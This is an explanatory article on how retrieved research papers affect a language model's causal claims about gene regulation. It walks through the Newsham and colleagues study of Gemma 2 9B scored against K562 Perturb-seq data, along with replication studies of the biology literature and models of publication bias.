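# How retrieving many conflicting papers affects a language model's causal claims in biology

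## Retrieval, causal claims and the experiments that test them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and places passages in a language model's input before the model answers. In biology the collection is usually the research literature, and many of the questions are causal. For example, a cancer biologist might ask whether lowering the activity of the gene ATR changes the activity of the gene CD47. A gene's activity here means how much messenger RNA (mRNA), the gene's working copy, the cell makes. ATR encodes a protein that detects DNA damage and delays cell division in response. CD47 encodes a protein on the cell surface that keeps immune cells from engulfing the cell. If lowering ATR activity also lowers CD47 activity, drugs that block ATR might also expose tumours to the immune system.

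The standard descriptions of ATR and CD47 don't connect the two genes, so a model has little to reason from. It needs a report of an experiment, either in its training data or in its input. Its prior belief is the answer it would give without any retrieved text. Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, put this question and 9,899 others like it to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and asked for a probability each time. For ATR and CD47, the model gave 0.25 from the gene names alone and at least 0.75 with two passages from the literature. The difference of at least 0.5 is the effect of retrieval on this one claim. An experiment is needed to determine whether the passages moved the model towards the truth.

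### From question to answer

Retrieval starts with a query, which may be the user's question as typed or a shorter string such as "ATR CD47". A search program then scores the passages in the collection against the query. Keyword search scores them by matching words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a passage a higher score the more often it contains the query's words, and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. According to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), keyword search remains competitive in biomedicine because gene names are rare and exact. But it does not recognize synonyms, so a search for "PON1" does not match a paper that uses only "paraoxonase 1", another name for the same gene.

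Embedding search depends much less on exact wording. A neural network converts the query and every passage into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. But this method can fail to distinguish closely related subjects. For example, a passage about ATM, another DNA-damage gene, may have an embedding very close to that of a passage about ATR. Some systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

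Whichever search it runs, the program keeps only the k highest-scoring passages (the "top k"), where the designer chooses k. Newsham and colleagues stopped at 100 for each gene pair because of memory limits. Many systems then rerank the shortlist with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and one passage together and scores the pair. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes this as more precise than comparing embeddings. It is also slower, so it runs only on the shortlist, and it cannot recover a paper that the first search missed. Finally, the program adds the remaining passages to the prompt and the model writes its answer. The passages are just more input to the model, and nothing in the mechanism forces the answer to follow them or to depart from the model's prior belief.

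Newsham and colleagues used a more specialised search tool, which Wei, Allot and colleagues (2024) describe in *PubTator 3.0*. Its software has processed about 36 million abstracts and 6 million full articles. It tags genes, diseases, chemicals, genetic variants, species and cell lines, and links each mention to a database identifier, which solves the PON1 problem. In the abstracts, it also labels relations between the tagged items. A search for two genes lists articles with a labelled relation between them first, followed by articles where the two names only appear close together. PubTator returned nothing for about 40% of the gene pairs, and in those cases the prompt included a note that an empty search does not rule out a link.

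### What makes a claim causal

A mention of two genes in the same sentence is very weak evidence of a causal link between them. The STRING database, which scores links between proteins, includes a count of how often their names appear together in text. *The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) uses such counts to find "functional associations", which can link proteins that bind, regulate or even oppose each other. Szklarczyk and colleagues also ran a language model over 1.2 billion protein pairs drawn from sentences in the literature, and it found a stated direction or sign of regulation in 3.5% of them. About three in four of the model's labels were right on a test set, so the 3.5% figure is rough, but the great majority of co-mentions contain no usable causal information.

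Correlation is stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish causation. If ATR and CD47 rise and fall together across a hundred tumours, ATR may regulate CD47, CD47 may regulate ATR, or some third factor may drive both. *Foundation models in omics research* identifies this ambiguity as a basic limit of models trained on gene-activity data. Search tools can further obscure the difference between correlation and causation. PubTator has a relation called "cause", but only for a chemical or genetic variant that triggers a disease. For two genes, the available labels are "interact", "positive correlate" and "negative correlate". A paper reporting that CD47 fell when researchers lowered ATR can therefore get the same label as a paper that only measured both.

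A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing would change another. The cleanest way to test one is to intervene on the first thing and compare the result with cases left alone. The two passages on ATR and CD47 meet this standard. In one, researchers treated tumour cells with a drug that inhibits ATR, and the drug limited the rise of CD47. The other makes the weaker claim that ATR inhibition may lower CD47. Both claims run from ATR to CD47, and neither passage shows whether CD47 affects ATR. Both also imply that the effect is positive, meaning that CD47 moves in the same direction as ATR.

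Effects can also be direct or indirect. Suppose gene A activates gene B, and B represses gene C. Lowering A lowers B, which raises C. A's effect on B is direct because no other measured variable lies between them. A's effect on C is indirect, and its sign is the product of the signs along the way, positive times negative, which is negative. An experimenter who lowered A while holding B steady would see no change in C. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what was measured, so in a study that left B out, A's effect on C would look like a single step. The claims "A does not regulate C" (meaning directly) and "A regulates C" (meaning by any route) can therefore seem to conflict across papers even though both are true of this chain.

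Indirect effects are common. Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, lowered the activity of thousands of genes one at a time in human T cells. Lowering DEXI changed the activity of SSB, and lowering SSB changed that of 115 other genes. Starting from 41 genes controlled by DNA regions linked to immune disease, they found 815 genes one step downstream and 4,356 of the 7,815 tested genes (56%) within two steps. These paths join links from separate experiments, so some end-to-end effects may be too small to measure. Still, we should expect to find that one gene affects another far more often when we count indirect routes than when we count only direct effects.

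### An answer key from the laboratory

Perturb-seq is an experiment that turns genes down, usually one per cell, and measures the activity of thousands of others in the same cells. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) targeted every expressed gene in K562, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. They used CRISPR interference, in which a short guide RNA steers a repressor protein to the chosen gene so that the cell makes less mRNA from it. Each cell in a mixed pool received guides against one gene. The researchers sequenced each cell's guides together with its mRNA to identify which gene they had turned down and how the activity of the others had changed. Cells whose guides matched no gene served as controls. They kept more than 2.5 million cells across screens in K562 and a second cell line. In K562,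 the typical target lost 85.5% of its mRNA.

Newsham and colleagues built their answer key from the K562 data. They took 100 genes that cancer papers mention often, which gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs. For each pair, they used a rank-based test to compare the second gene's mRNA levels in cells with the first gene lowered and in control cells. They drew an arrow wherever the two distributions differed significantly after correction for the large number of tests, which gave 201 arrows. One runs from ATR to CD47, but there is none from CD47 to ATR. The arrows have a direction but no sign, because the test detects only whether the second gene's mRNA changed, not whether it rose or fell. They represent total effects, both direct and indirect, as does any comparison of perturbed with unperturbed cells. *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* applies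 a statistical method to data from the same set of screens to identify the direct effects.

The key applies to K562 cells, but it is doubtful how well it applies to other cells. Replogle and colleagues repeated part of the screen in K562 at a different time point and found a median correlation of 0.50 between the two sets of responses. The median correlation between K562 and RPE1, a non-cancerous line from the retina, was 0.23. An older and much smaller comparison, *Regulatory interdependence of myeloid transcription factors revealed by Matrix RNAi analysis*, covered nine regulatory genes in two cell lines and found no regulatory links in common.

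It also applies only to mRNA. *Anti-cancer immune responses to DNA damage response inhibitors*, a review by Carlsen and El-Deiry (2022), reports that drugs that inhibit ATR seem to raise the mRNA of PD-L1, another gene that tumours use against the immune system, while lowering the PD-L1 protein. A paper that measures the protein and a screen that measures the mRNA could therefore report effects of opposite sign and both be correct.

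The key also contains errors. Its statistical threshold allows about one in twenty arrows to be false. About 7.5% of the knockdowns also reduced the expression of a neighbouring gene, so an effect may be attributed to the wrong gene. The screen can also miss weak effects, so a missing arrow does not show that there is no effect.

### Scoring a model against the key

With 201 true pairs out of 9,900, a model that always answered 0 would be right 98% of the time without identifying any true pair. Newsham and colleagues therefore used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a model might score four ordered pairs from the earlier chain A → B → C as follows.

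| Ordered pair | In the key? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | yes | 0.80 |
| A → C | yes | 0.30 |
| B → A | no | 0.40 |
| C → A | no | 0.10 |

Comparing each of the two true pairs with each of the two false ones gives four comparisons. A → B ranks above both false pairs. A → C, the indirect effect, ranks above C → A but below B → A. The true pair ranks higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

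AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.75, so it doesn't show whether a stated 0.80 deserves 80% confidence. It can also make a model look better than it is when true cases are rare. For example, a model that gave a score of 1 to 80% of the true pairs and 20% of the false ones in the K562 key, and 0 to everything else, would have an AUROC of 0.8. But it would flag about 161 true pairs and 1,940 false ones, so only one flag in thirteen would be correct.

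### Three ways to go wrong

When a model retrieves papers and gives a wrong causal answer, the error may come from the search, the papers or how the model used them.

In a retrieval failure, the right paper never reaches the prompt. Gene pairs seem especially prone to this. Wei and colleagues checked the top 20 PubTator results for each of 12 searches and found that 216 of the 240 articles supported a relation between the two search terms. For the two gene–gene searches, only 12 and 11 of the 20 articles did. The search tool can also make a large difference with the same model. On eight biomedical questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave 36 citations without any search, and 2 of them supported the claim. With ordinary PubMed search, 22 of 34 citations supported the claim, and with PubTator, 279 of 292 did. PubTator's developers ran these tests themselves on a handful of questions, and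 a supporting paper may still report only an association.

A source failure occurs when the retrieved paper is wrong or is right about a different context. Hsieh, Krishnan and Wu (2022), in *Atr-Mediated CD47 and Pd-L1 Up-Regulation*, found that colorectal cancer cells raise CD47 through ATR signalling after radiation. The K562 cells in the screen came from a different cancer and received no radiation. A model that applied this finding to K562 cells would match the answer key, but the paper alone would not justify doing so.

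A combination failure occurs when the prompt contains the information the model needs but the model still answers incorrectly. The model might count three reports of one experiment as three experiments, overlook the only study in the right cell type, or keep its prior answer despite good evidence against it. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, tested a simple version by planting errors in the retrieved items, which were labelled examples rather than papers. Their models were small or are now old, the largest being Qwen2.5 32B. On a test of whether one biomedical statement follows from another, the best system scored 91.2 out of 100 with correctly labelled examples, 63.2 with no examples, and 58.5 when every label was wrong. Its measured rate of recognising harmful examples on that test was zero. On one text-classification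 task, however, mislabelling every example lowered the score by less than two points.

The final answer alone rarely shows which failure produced it. One check is to put a passage known to be correct and relevant into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer is now correct, the problem was in the search or the papers it returned. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is in how the model uses evidence, and a better search engine will not help.

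## How far the biological literature can be trusted about causes

Even a perfect search returns only what biologists have published, and some of that is wrong. Biologists rarely repeat each other's experiments, so nobody knows the overall error rate. But a few projects have compared many published claims about drugs and genes with new laboratory measurements. In these tests, claims from a single paper predicted even the direction of an effect only modestly better than chance. Claims reported by several separate groups did much better.

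### Seventy-four claims tested by robot

In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) ran text-mining software on 12,260 breast cancer papers and extracted about 35,925 statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene. They had the resources to test 74. They chose genes that appear in two existing models of breast cancer, and drugs that were easy to buy and were either used or studied as cancer treatments or taken as dietary supplements. One statement was that curcumin, a compound from turmeric, lowers the activity of the gene CCND1.

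Two teams tested the statements with a robot called Eve, working months apart in the same laboratory with closely related protocols. They used two breast cancer cell lines, MCF7, which has oestrogen receptors, and MDA-MB-231, which lacks them. They treated the cells with each drug at a single concentration, measured the gene's mRNA, and counted the replicates in which it rose and those in which it fell. If a drug had no effect, a rise and a fall would be equally likely, so all six of six replicates would move the same way only about 3% of the time. The teams called a result significant if the probability of getting it by chance was below 5%.

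| Term | What it required | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change, seen by at least one team in at least one cell line | 43 |
| Reproducible | A significant change in the direction the paper reported, in the same cell line | 6 |
| Robust | A significant change in the direction the paper reported, in a different cell line | 16 |

The last two rows add up to the 22 successes that Roper and colleagues report. One statement, that the drug vorinostat lowers CCND1, appears in both rows, so the successes cover 21 different statements, or 28% of the 74.

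A statement counted as "repeatable" if Eve's measurements showed a change, even if it was the opposite of the one in the paper. Of the 43 repeatable statements, 21 had measurements that showed the reported change and 13 had measurements that showed only the opposite change. The remaining 9 fit neither group, in some cases because human readers could not find the statement in the paper. If both directions were equally likely, 21 or more of the 34 clear cases would match the paper about one time in nine.

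Some of the reversals are hard to dismiss as noise. One paper reported that resveratrol, a compound found in grapes, raises the tumour suppressor PTEN in MCF7 cells, but in the tests PTEN fell in both cell lines. Quercetin lowered NFKB1 in MCF7, as expected from the literature, but raised it in MDA-MB-231. The same team ran both quercetin tests, so the cell line is the most likely explanation for the difference. The most consistent reversal involved etoposide, which lowered p53 for both teams in both cell lines, although the extracted statement was that it raises p53. The researchers reread the paper and found that the mismatch arose because it described a variant form of p53.

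We can't extend the 28% to biology as a whole, or even to the other 35,851 statements, because the 74 were chosen deliberately and many involved plant compounds such as curcumin. The teams used one concentration and one kind of measurement, and they measured mRNA even where the original paper had measured protein. Most of the original papers had also used a different kind of cell. A drug that did nothing under these conditions might still work as reported under the original ones. The 28% could also be too high. With two teams and two cell lines, each statement had up to four chances to pass a 5% threshold, so as many as 14 of the 74 could have counted as repeatable by luck.

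### Fifty thousand claims against a drug screen

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, examined more claims in less detail. They took the claims from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, whose curators read papers and record findings such as "this drug increases the expression of this gene". They compared the claims with L1000, a US government programme that exposed dozens of human cell lines to thousands of drugs and recorded how gene activity responded. They could match 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers, which contained 60,159 findings supporting the claims and 4,253 against them.

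For each claim, Danchev and colleagues pooled the L1000 results across cell lines, doses and durations into a single score. They counted the claim as replicated if the score had the same sign as the published effect, whatever its size. To estimate how often the signs would match by chance, they shuffled the scores among the claims many times. The signs matched for 55.6% of claims in the real data, compared with 50.3% in the shuffled data. The match rate was 60.4% for the 41% of claims where L1000 showed a consistent effect across conditions, and they used only these claims in the rest of their analysis.

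These rates probably make the literature look worse than it is, because L1000 also has errors. *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning* (Lim and Pavlidis, 2021) compared L1000 with an earlier version of the same resource. For the same drug at the same dose in the same cell line, the average correlation between the two sets of gene responses was only 0.05 to 0.11. If L1000 gave the right direction 70% of the time and papers gave it 75% of the time, with unrelated errors, they would agree in 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of cases, even though only 25% of the papers' claims would be wrong. Comparisons between groups of claims are safer, since errors in L1000 should affect all the groups.

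Danchev and colleagues compared well-supported claims with poorly supported ones by estimating θ (theta), the chance that a published finding about a claim supports it. They started with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any papers are examined. If the findings are independent, the probability of seeing s supporting and o opposing ones is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᵒ. Multiplying this by the uniform prior leaves its shape unchanged, so the updated distribution of θ (the posterior) is Beta(1 + s, 1 + o), with mean (1 + s)/(2 + s + o).

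With three findings against one, this gives Beta(4, 2) and a mean of 4/6. With nine against one, it gives Beta(10, 2) and a mean of 10/12.

| Findings for and against | Posterior | Mean of θ | θ is above this with 95% probability | Probability that θ is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 3 and 1 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 81% |
| 9 and 1 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 99.4% |

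Three papers supporting a claim and one opposing it give the same mean for θ as a single unopposed paper, with only slightly more certainty. Danchev and colleagues sorted claims by how clearly θ lay above 0.5. A nine-to-one split would go in their top class, but a three-to-one split would go in the "Low" class with single-paper claims, because the middle 68% of the distribution for θ still extends below 0.5. Even a θ close to 1 only means that papers tend to support the claim, and they could all share the same mistake.

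Widely supported claims were more likely to replicate. Claims in the top class, with about seven papers each, matched L1000 45.5% more often than chance, though the margin of error was large (22% to 74%). Claims with about three papers matched 34.5% more often than chance. Claims with two papers matched only 16.2% more often, no improvement on the 19.0% for the Low class. But 89% of the claims had just one supporting paper and another 8% had two, so for most drug–gene pairs, retrieving more papers can't help much because there are hardly any more to retrieve.

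### When papers share authors

A count of papers overstates the evidence when the papers depend on each other. Danchev and colleagues compared pairs of papers about the same claim. Pairs that shared an author agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs with no author in common, so disagreement was about ten times as common between separate teams.

Agreement between connected authors is weaker evidence that a claim is right. Among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, those from connected authors matched L1000 less often. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims whose papers' author lists overlapped least as for those whose lists overlapped most. Independence of methods mattered about as much. The researchers also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people appear on most of the papers and everyone else appears on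 one. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were about a third of those for the least centralised. A widely supported claim that came only from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

Danchev and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups share methods and expectations, and don't publish results that don't fit. Early dominance by one group may also discourage outsiders from working on the claim. A more innocent explanation is that a group that always uses the same cell line may keep finding a real effect that disappears in an average over many cell lines. The analysis adjusted for how much each effect varied within L1000, which should account for some of this, but claims were not randomly assigned to communities.

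The Beta calculation can greatly overstate the evidence when papers are not independent. Suppose that eight of the nine supporting papers in the last row of the table describe the same experiment. There are then only two independent supporting results and one opposing result, and the probability that θ is above 0.5 falls from 99.4% to 69%. In most real cases the reports overlap only in part, and there are formulas for discounting them accordingly.

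Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, made a similar comparison for genes that act on other genes, which is closer to the question about ATR and CD47. They compared two collections of claims that software had extracted from abstracts with L1000 experiments in which researchers had forced cells to overproduce a gene. The correlation was negligible across all the claims, but much higher for links that many papers had reported. Software errors explain some of the weakness, since only about a quarter of the extractions in one collection were correct. An expert rejected as wrong or ambiguous all 150 statements from that collection about TP53 acting on CDKN1A, one of the best-known links in cancer biology. But the correlation was also negligible for the other collection, which was 95% accurate.

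Belikov and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict which claims would hold up, using features such as the number of separate communities behind each one. The models did little better than chance at predicting whether a claimed link had any consistent effect, with an AUROC of 0.58 for the more accurate collection and 0.54 for the other. When there was an effect, they were much better at predicting whether the paper had its direction right (0.77 and 0.74). Claims from more communities were more often right, and claims whose papers shared authors, institutions and references were more often wrong. Journal prestige did not improve the predictions, whereas Danchev and colleagues had found that claims in prominent journals replicated somewhat more often.

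These studies are not fully independent of each other either. Rzhetsky is an author of all three, and two of them rely on L1000.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Unpublished results distort the literature even when every paper is honest and independent. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled a community that repeatedly tests one claim. Each test comes out positive with probability α if the claim is false, and negative with probability β if it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers start 50% sure of the claim and update their belief with each paper by Bayes' rule, as if journals published everything. They accept the claim as fact once they are 99.9% sure it is true and reject it once they are 99.9% sure it is false.

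If the false positive rate (α) is 0.05 and the false negative rate (β) is 0.4, a positive result is twelve times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (0.60 against 0.05). Each positive paper therefore multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 12, and each negative paper multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Three positive papers raise the odds from 1:1 to 1,728:1, a probability above 99.9%.

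Now suppose that the claim is false and that journals publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten. Out of 100 tests, about 5 come out positive by chance, and all 5 are published, along with 9 or 10 of the 95 negative results. Most of the published papers are therefore negative, yet readers' odds in favour of the claim rise more than sixtyfold, because each positive paper raises the odds by more than each negative paper lowers them. Readers who knew what share of negative results was published would not make this mistake, because a true claim would produce about 94% positive papers at the same publication rates, and this one produces 34%. But readers seldom know how many negative results are missing.

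With these error rates, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to become accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Demanding more evidence often doesn't help, because if each new paper raises belief in the claim on average, more papers raise it further. Careless or selective analysis makes the problem worse. If the false negative rate is 20% and the real false positive rate is 25% but papers report it as 5%, false claims can become accepted even if every negative result is published.

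Real publication rates for negative results can fall below the 20% threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies that companies had registered with the US drug regulator, so outsiders could count the unpublished ones. Of the 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive, while only 3 of the 24 negative studies were published as negative and another 5 were published with their results recast as positive. Laboratory experiments are rarely registered in this way, so the corresponding rate for claims about genes is unknown.

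The model probably overestimates how often false claims about gene regulation become accepted as fact. It allows only one kind of positive result, whereas a drug can raise or lower a gene's expression. If the drug has no effect, false positives should occur in both directions, and readers should notice the disagreement. Journals may also publish more negative results once a claim is widely believed, which in the model greatly reduces the number of false claims accepted as fact. And if false claims routinely gathered wide support, Danchev and colleagues would not have found that well-supported claims replicate better. Their results for centralised communities, however, are close to what the model predicts.

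### What a search brings back

Several of the passages a search returns can repeat a single finding. Belikov and colleagues used only abstracts because claims elsewhere in a paper often just repeat a finding from a paper it cites. In the more accurate of their two collections, only about 32% of all extracted claims came from abstracts. A program that searches full articles will pick up many of these restatements, each from a paper with a different title and authors.

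Researchers can also overlook dissenting papers when they choose what to cite. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how researchers mapped the citations in 51 studies of patients who had tumours removed from their lungs. The studies cited each other heavily, but only two of their citations were to a paper that questioned whether the operation was effective.

Some apparently separate papers may come from the same template. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on 2,202 retracted papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. They then used it to look for similar titles and abstracts in cancer research from 1999 to 2024. It flagged more than 260,000 of 2.6 million papers (Mathur, 2026, *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding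 cancer research worldwide*). QUT (2026), the university of one of the researchers, stresses that these are not confirmed cases of fraud. But if even a modest share are fabricated, a search on a popular cancer gene could return several of them.

Negative results pose the opposite problem, because they often go unpublished and a search can't find them. Nearly all the gene pairs in the K562 answer key showed no detectable effect. To support the answer "no" for one of those pairs, a model would need a passage reporting that someone changed the first gene and the second stayed the same. Such passages are scarce, and the more accurate of the two extraction programs that Belikov and colleagues used never recorded them. An empty search could therefore mean that nobody has done the experiment, or that someone did it, saw no effect and didn't report it. Researchers who run large screens do release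 the pairs that showed no effect, but as data tables, which a search for text passages will usually miss.

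## What retrieved papers did to a model's claims about gene causation

Newsham and colleagues used the K562 screen, a data table that a text search usually misses, to test whether the papers a search does return improve a model's causal claims. On the whole, the papers made the claims slightly worse. Gemma 2 9B ranked the 9,900 gene pairs with an AUROC of 0.587 when its prompt contained only the gene names, and 0.551 when it also contained passages from papers. For ATR and CD47, however, two passages were enough to produce a confident and correct answer.

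Earlier researchers had no experimental results against which to check each of a model's claims. In *LLM4GRN*, Afonja, Sheth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B propose whole networks of gene regulation. They judged each network by whether artificial cell data generated from it resembled real data, which tests any single link between genes only very indirectly. Newsham and colleagues, in work presented at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, could compare each claim with the result of an intervention.

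### One question in 105 versions

In the basic prompt, Newsham and colleagues cast Gemma 2 as an expert biologist and asked to what extent one gene has a causal effect on another. The model had to reply with a probability to two decimal places. They restarted the model after every question so that one answer could not influence the next. They recorded a missing number as 0, which happened in fewer than 0.33% of cases.

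The prompt was ambiguous about whether the number meant the probability of a causal effect or its strength. It described the number as a probability but defined 0 as no causal effect and 1 as a very strong one. If a gene certainly has a small effect on another, the probability is 1 but the strength might be 0.2. The answer key records only whether the screen detected an effect.

The researchers then varied three parts of the prompt.

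- **Experimental context (seven versions).** The prompt could name the disease that K562 cells come from (chronic myelogenous leukaemia, or CML), state that the measurement was mRNA, or do both. It could also tell the model to give priority to evidence such as knockout studies and to reflect any uncertainty in its answer. The fullest version described the Perturb-seq screen itself.
- **Information about the genes (five versions).** The prompt could include short descriptions of the two genes from RefSeq, a US government reference collection, or passages from papers. Each came with or without a caveat that the model should treat it as supplementary.
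- **Reasoning (three versions).** The model could answer at once, write a sentence or two of reasoning first, or set out the case for an effect, the case against and a conclusion.

This gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 prompts. The researchers found the passages by searching PubTator for each pair, using relation labels that don't distinguish interventions from correlations. Some runs with papers took 32 hours on a single graphics processor, so the researchers didn't use a larger model.

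### ATR and CD47

Newsham and colleagues first tried several additions on ATR and CD47. They did not use two of these on the full set of pairs: a false sentence denying that ATR affects CD47, and a set of sentences that contradicted each other about the effect. The K562 key has an arrow from ATR to CD47 but not the reverse, so a good answer is high in the first column and low in the second.

| Added to the prompt | ATR → CD47 | CD47 → ATR |
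|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The disease (CML) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Descriptions of both genes | 0 | 0.02 |
| Two supporting passages | at least 0.75 | 0 |
| A false sentence denying the effect | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory sentences | 0.75 | 0 |

Given only the gene names, Gemma 2 slightly favoured the right direction, with a gap of 0.10 between the two directions. Naming the disease widened the gap to 0.30, but adding the gene descriptions removed it. The descriptions were accurate but contained nothing to connect the two genes. When asked for guided reasoning, Gemma 2 gave the lack of a known link as a reason for a low probability. It was treating the absence of a link in two short summaries as evidence that there is no link.

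The model followed the false sentence completely, although its prior belief was only 0.25, so the sentence had little to change. Its answer to the contradictory sentences is harder to interpret. A score of 0.75 is correct, and it might mean that Gemma 2 gave more weight to the true sentences. But a model that accepted any sentence asserting an effect, regardless of the others, would give the same answer. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test a similar mixture about a pair with no effect, and they report no such test. We also can't tell whether the opposing sentences lowered the score, because the researchers report the result for the supporting passages only as "at least 0.75".

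### All 9,900 pairs

The next table gives AUROCs for the full set when the model answered at once. Each is the average of ten runs.

| Experimental context | No gene information | Gene descriptions | Papers | Papers with caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.551 | 0.547 |
| Disease | 0.617 | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.558 |
| mRNA | 0.624 | 0.572 | 0.551 | 0.546 |
| Disease and mRNA | 0.625 | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
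| Advice on evidence | 0.583 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Disease, mRNA and advice | 0.624 | 0.565 | 0.580 | 0.567 |
| Disease, mRNA and screen | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.575 |

Without papers, stating the disease and the measurement raised the AUROC from 0.587 to 0.625, the best result in the study. Stating either one alone gave most of that gain. Adding papers lowered the score in every comparison, by 0.019 to 0.073, and by 0.045 on average. Adding a caveat to treat the papers as supplementary lowered it slightly further each time.

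Gene descriptions lowered the score by an average of 0.039, nearly as much as papers did. The descriptions come from a single reference source and contain no dispute about whether one gene affects the other, so a drop of this size can occur without disagreement between papers. Any text about the two genes may have made Gemma 2's guesses slightly worse.

It is safer to conclude that the papers did not help than that they did harm, because the differences are small and uncertain. A fall from 0.587 to 0.551 means that a randomly chosen true pair outranks a randomly chosen false one 36 fewer times in 1,000. Newsham and colleagues report standard errors below 0.006, but these only measure how much the model's answers varied between runs. The key has only 201 true pairs, which by a standard formula is enough to give each AUROC an uncertainty of about 0.02. The difference between two prompts is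 probably more certain than this, because both were tested on the same pairs. But all seven rows share those pairs, so they are not seven independent confirmations. The 0.625 is also likely to be a little too high, since the researchers chose that prompt as the best of many using the same key they scored it with.

An AUROC above 0.5 also doesn't show that a model can identify which gene affects which. Suppose researchers turn down ten genes in turn and measure genes X and Y. X responds to five of the ten, and Y responds to none. A model that scores every pair ending in X as 1 and every pair ending in Y as 0 has an AUROC of 0.83, even though its scores don't distinguish the five genes that affect X from the five that don't. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared scores within each measured gene, so a model couldn't gain from scoring responsive genes higher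 overall. The AUROCs of several models that had looked useful fell to about 0.5. On K562 data, the newer Qwen3.5 9B, prompted with retrieved biological background, scored 0.511 overall and 0.485 within genes. Newsham and colleagues report only overall AUROCs, so some or all of Gemma 2's advantage over guessing may come from giving higher scores to genes that tend to respond.

Asking the model to reason first barely improved its scores when it had papers. The guided version asked for evidence on both sides, which seems well suited to conflicting passages. With papers and no experimental context, it changed the AUROC by 0.0001. When the prompt also included the disease and the measurement, it added 0.005. The largest change came without papers, where it lowered the score for the full description of the screen from 0.623 to about 0.549. The shorter kind of reasoning did not improve the scores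 either. Newsham and colleagues suspect that reasoning made the model less likely to commit to an answer. They also limited the guided answers to 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and Gemma 2, unlike many later models, was not trained for long reasoning.

They compared Gemma 2 with STRING, a database of protein links that offers a way to use existing knowledge without a language model. STRING's combined scores had an AUROC of 0.460, lower than Gemma 2's with any of the prompts in the table. But the scores are symmetric, so they are the same for ATR → CD47 and CD47 → ATR. The researchers allowed for this by ignoring direction in STRING's answer key, so the database and the model were scored against different keys. Szklarczyk and colleagues have since added directions of regulation to the database, which would allow a fairer comparison.

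### Whether the passages carried any information

If researchers write about two genes together mainly because one affects the other, gene pairs that are discussed together in papers should be causal more often than pairs that aren't. Newsham and colleagues counted the causal pairs in both groups.

| | Effect in K562 | No detected effect | Total | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage | 123 | 5,639 | 5,762 | 2.1% |
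| No passage | 78 | 4,060 | 4,138 | 1.9% |

In the paper, the table caption attributes the literature links to STRING, but the description of the test refers to the PubTator search. The counts also fit PubTator, since 42% of pairs have no passage here and the PubTator search found nothing for about 40%.

The difference between 2.1% and 1.9% is tiny. A one-sided exact test gave p = 0.21, so a gap at least this large in this direction would appear about one time in five if literature and causation were unrelated. With only 201 effects, the data are consistent with pairs in the literature being anywhere from about 15% less likely to about 50% more likely to be causal, which is too wide a range to support the researchers' conclusion that there is no correlation. The real uncertainty is larger, because each search counts twice, once for each direction.

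Even so, the existence of a paper about a pair was almost useless for predicting whether the pair was true. A model that gave 1 to every pair with a passage and 0 to every pair without one would flag 61.2% of the true pairs and 58.1% of the false ones, for an AUROC of 0.515.

The choice of genes may explain part of this, because two heavily studied cancer genes are likely to appear together in some paper whether or not one affects the other. A joint mention of two obscure genes might be stronger evidence of a causal link.

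The count also leaves out the content of the passages. A passage reporting that CD47 fell after researchers blocked ATR is far more informative than one listing both genes as drug targets, but either one puts its pair in the top row. Newsham and colleagues did not test whether the content was informative, which would require reading the passages, recording the effect each one reported and comparing it with the screen.

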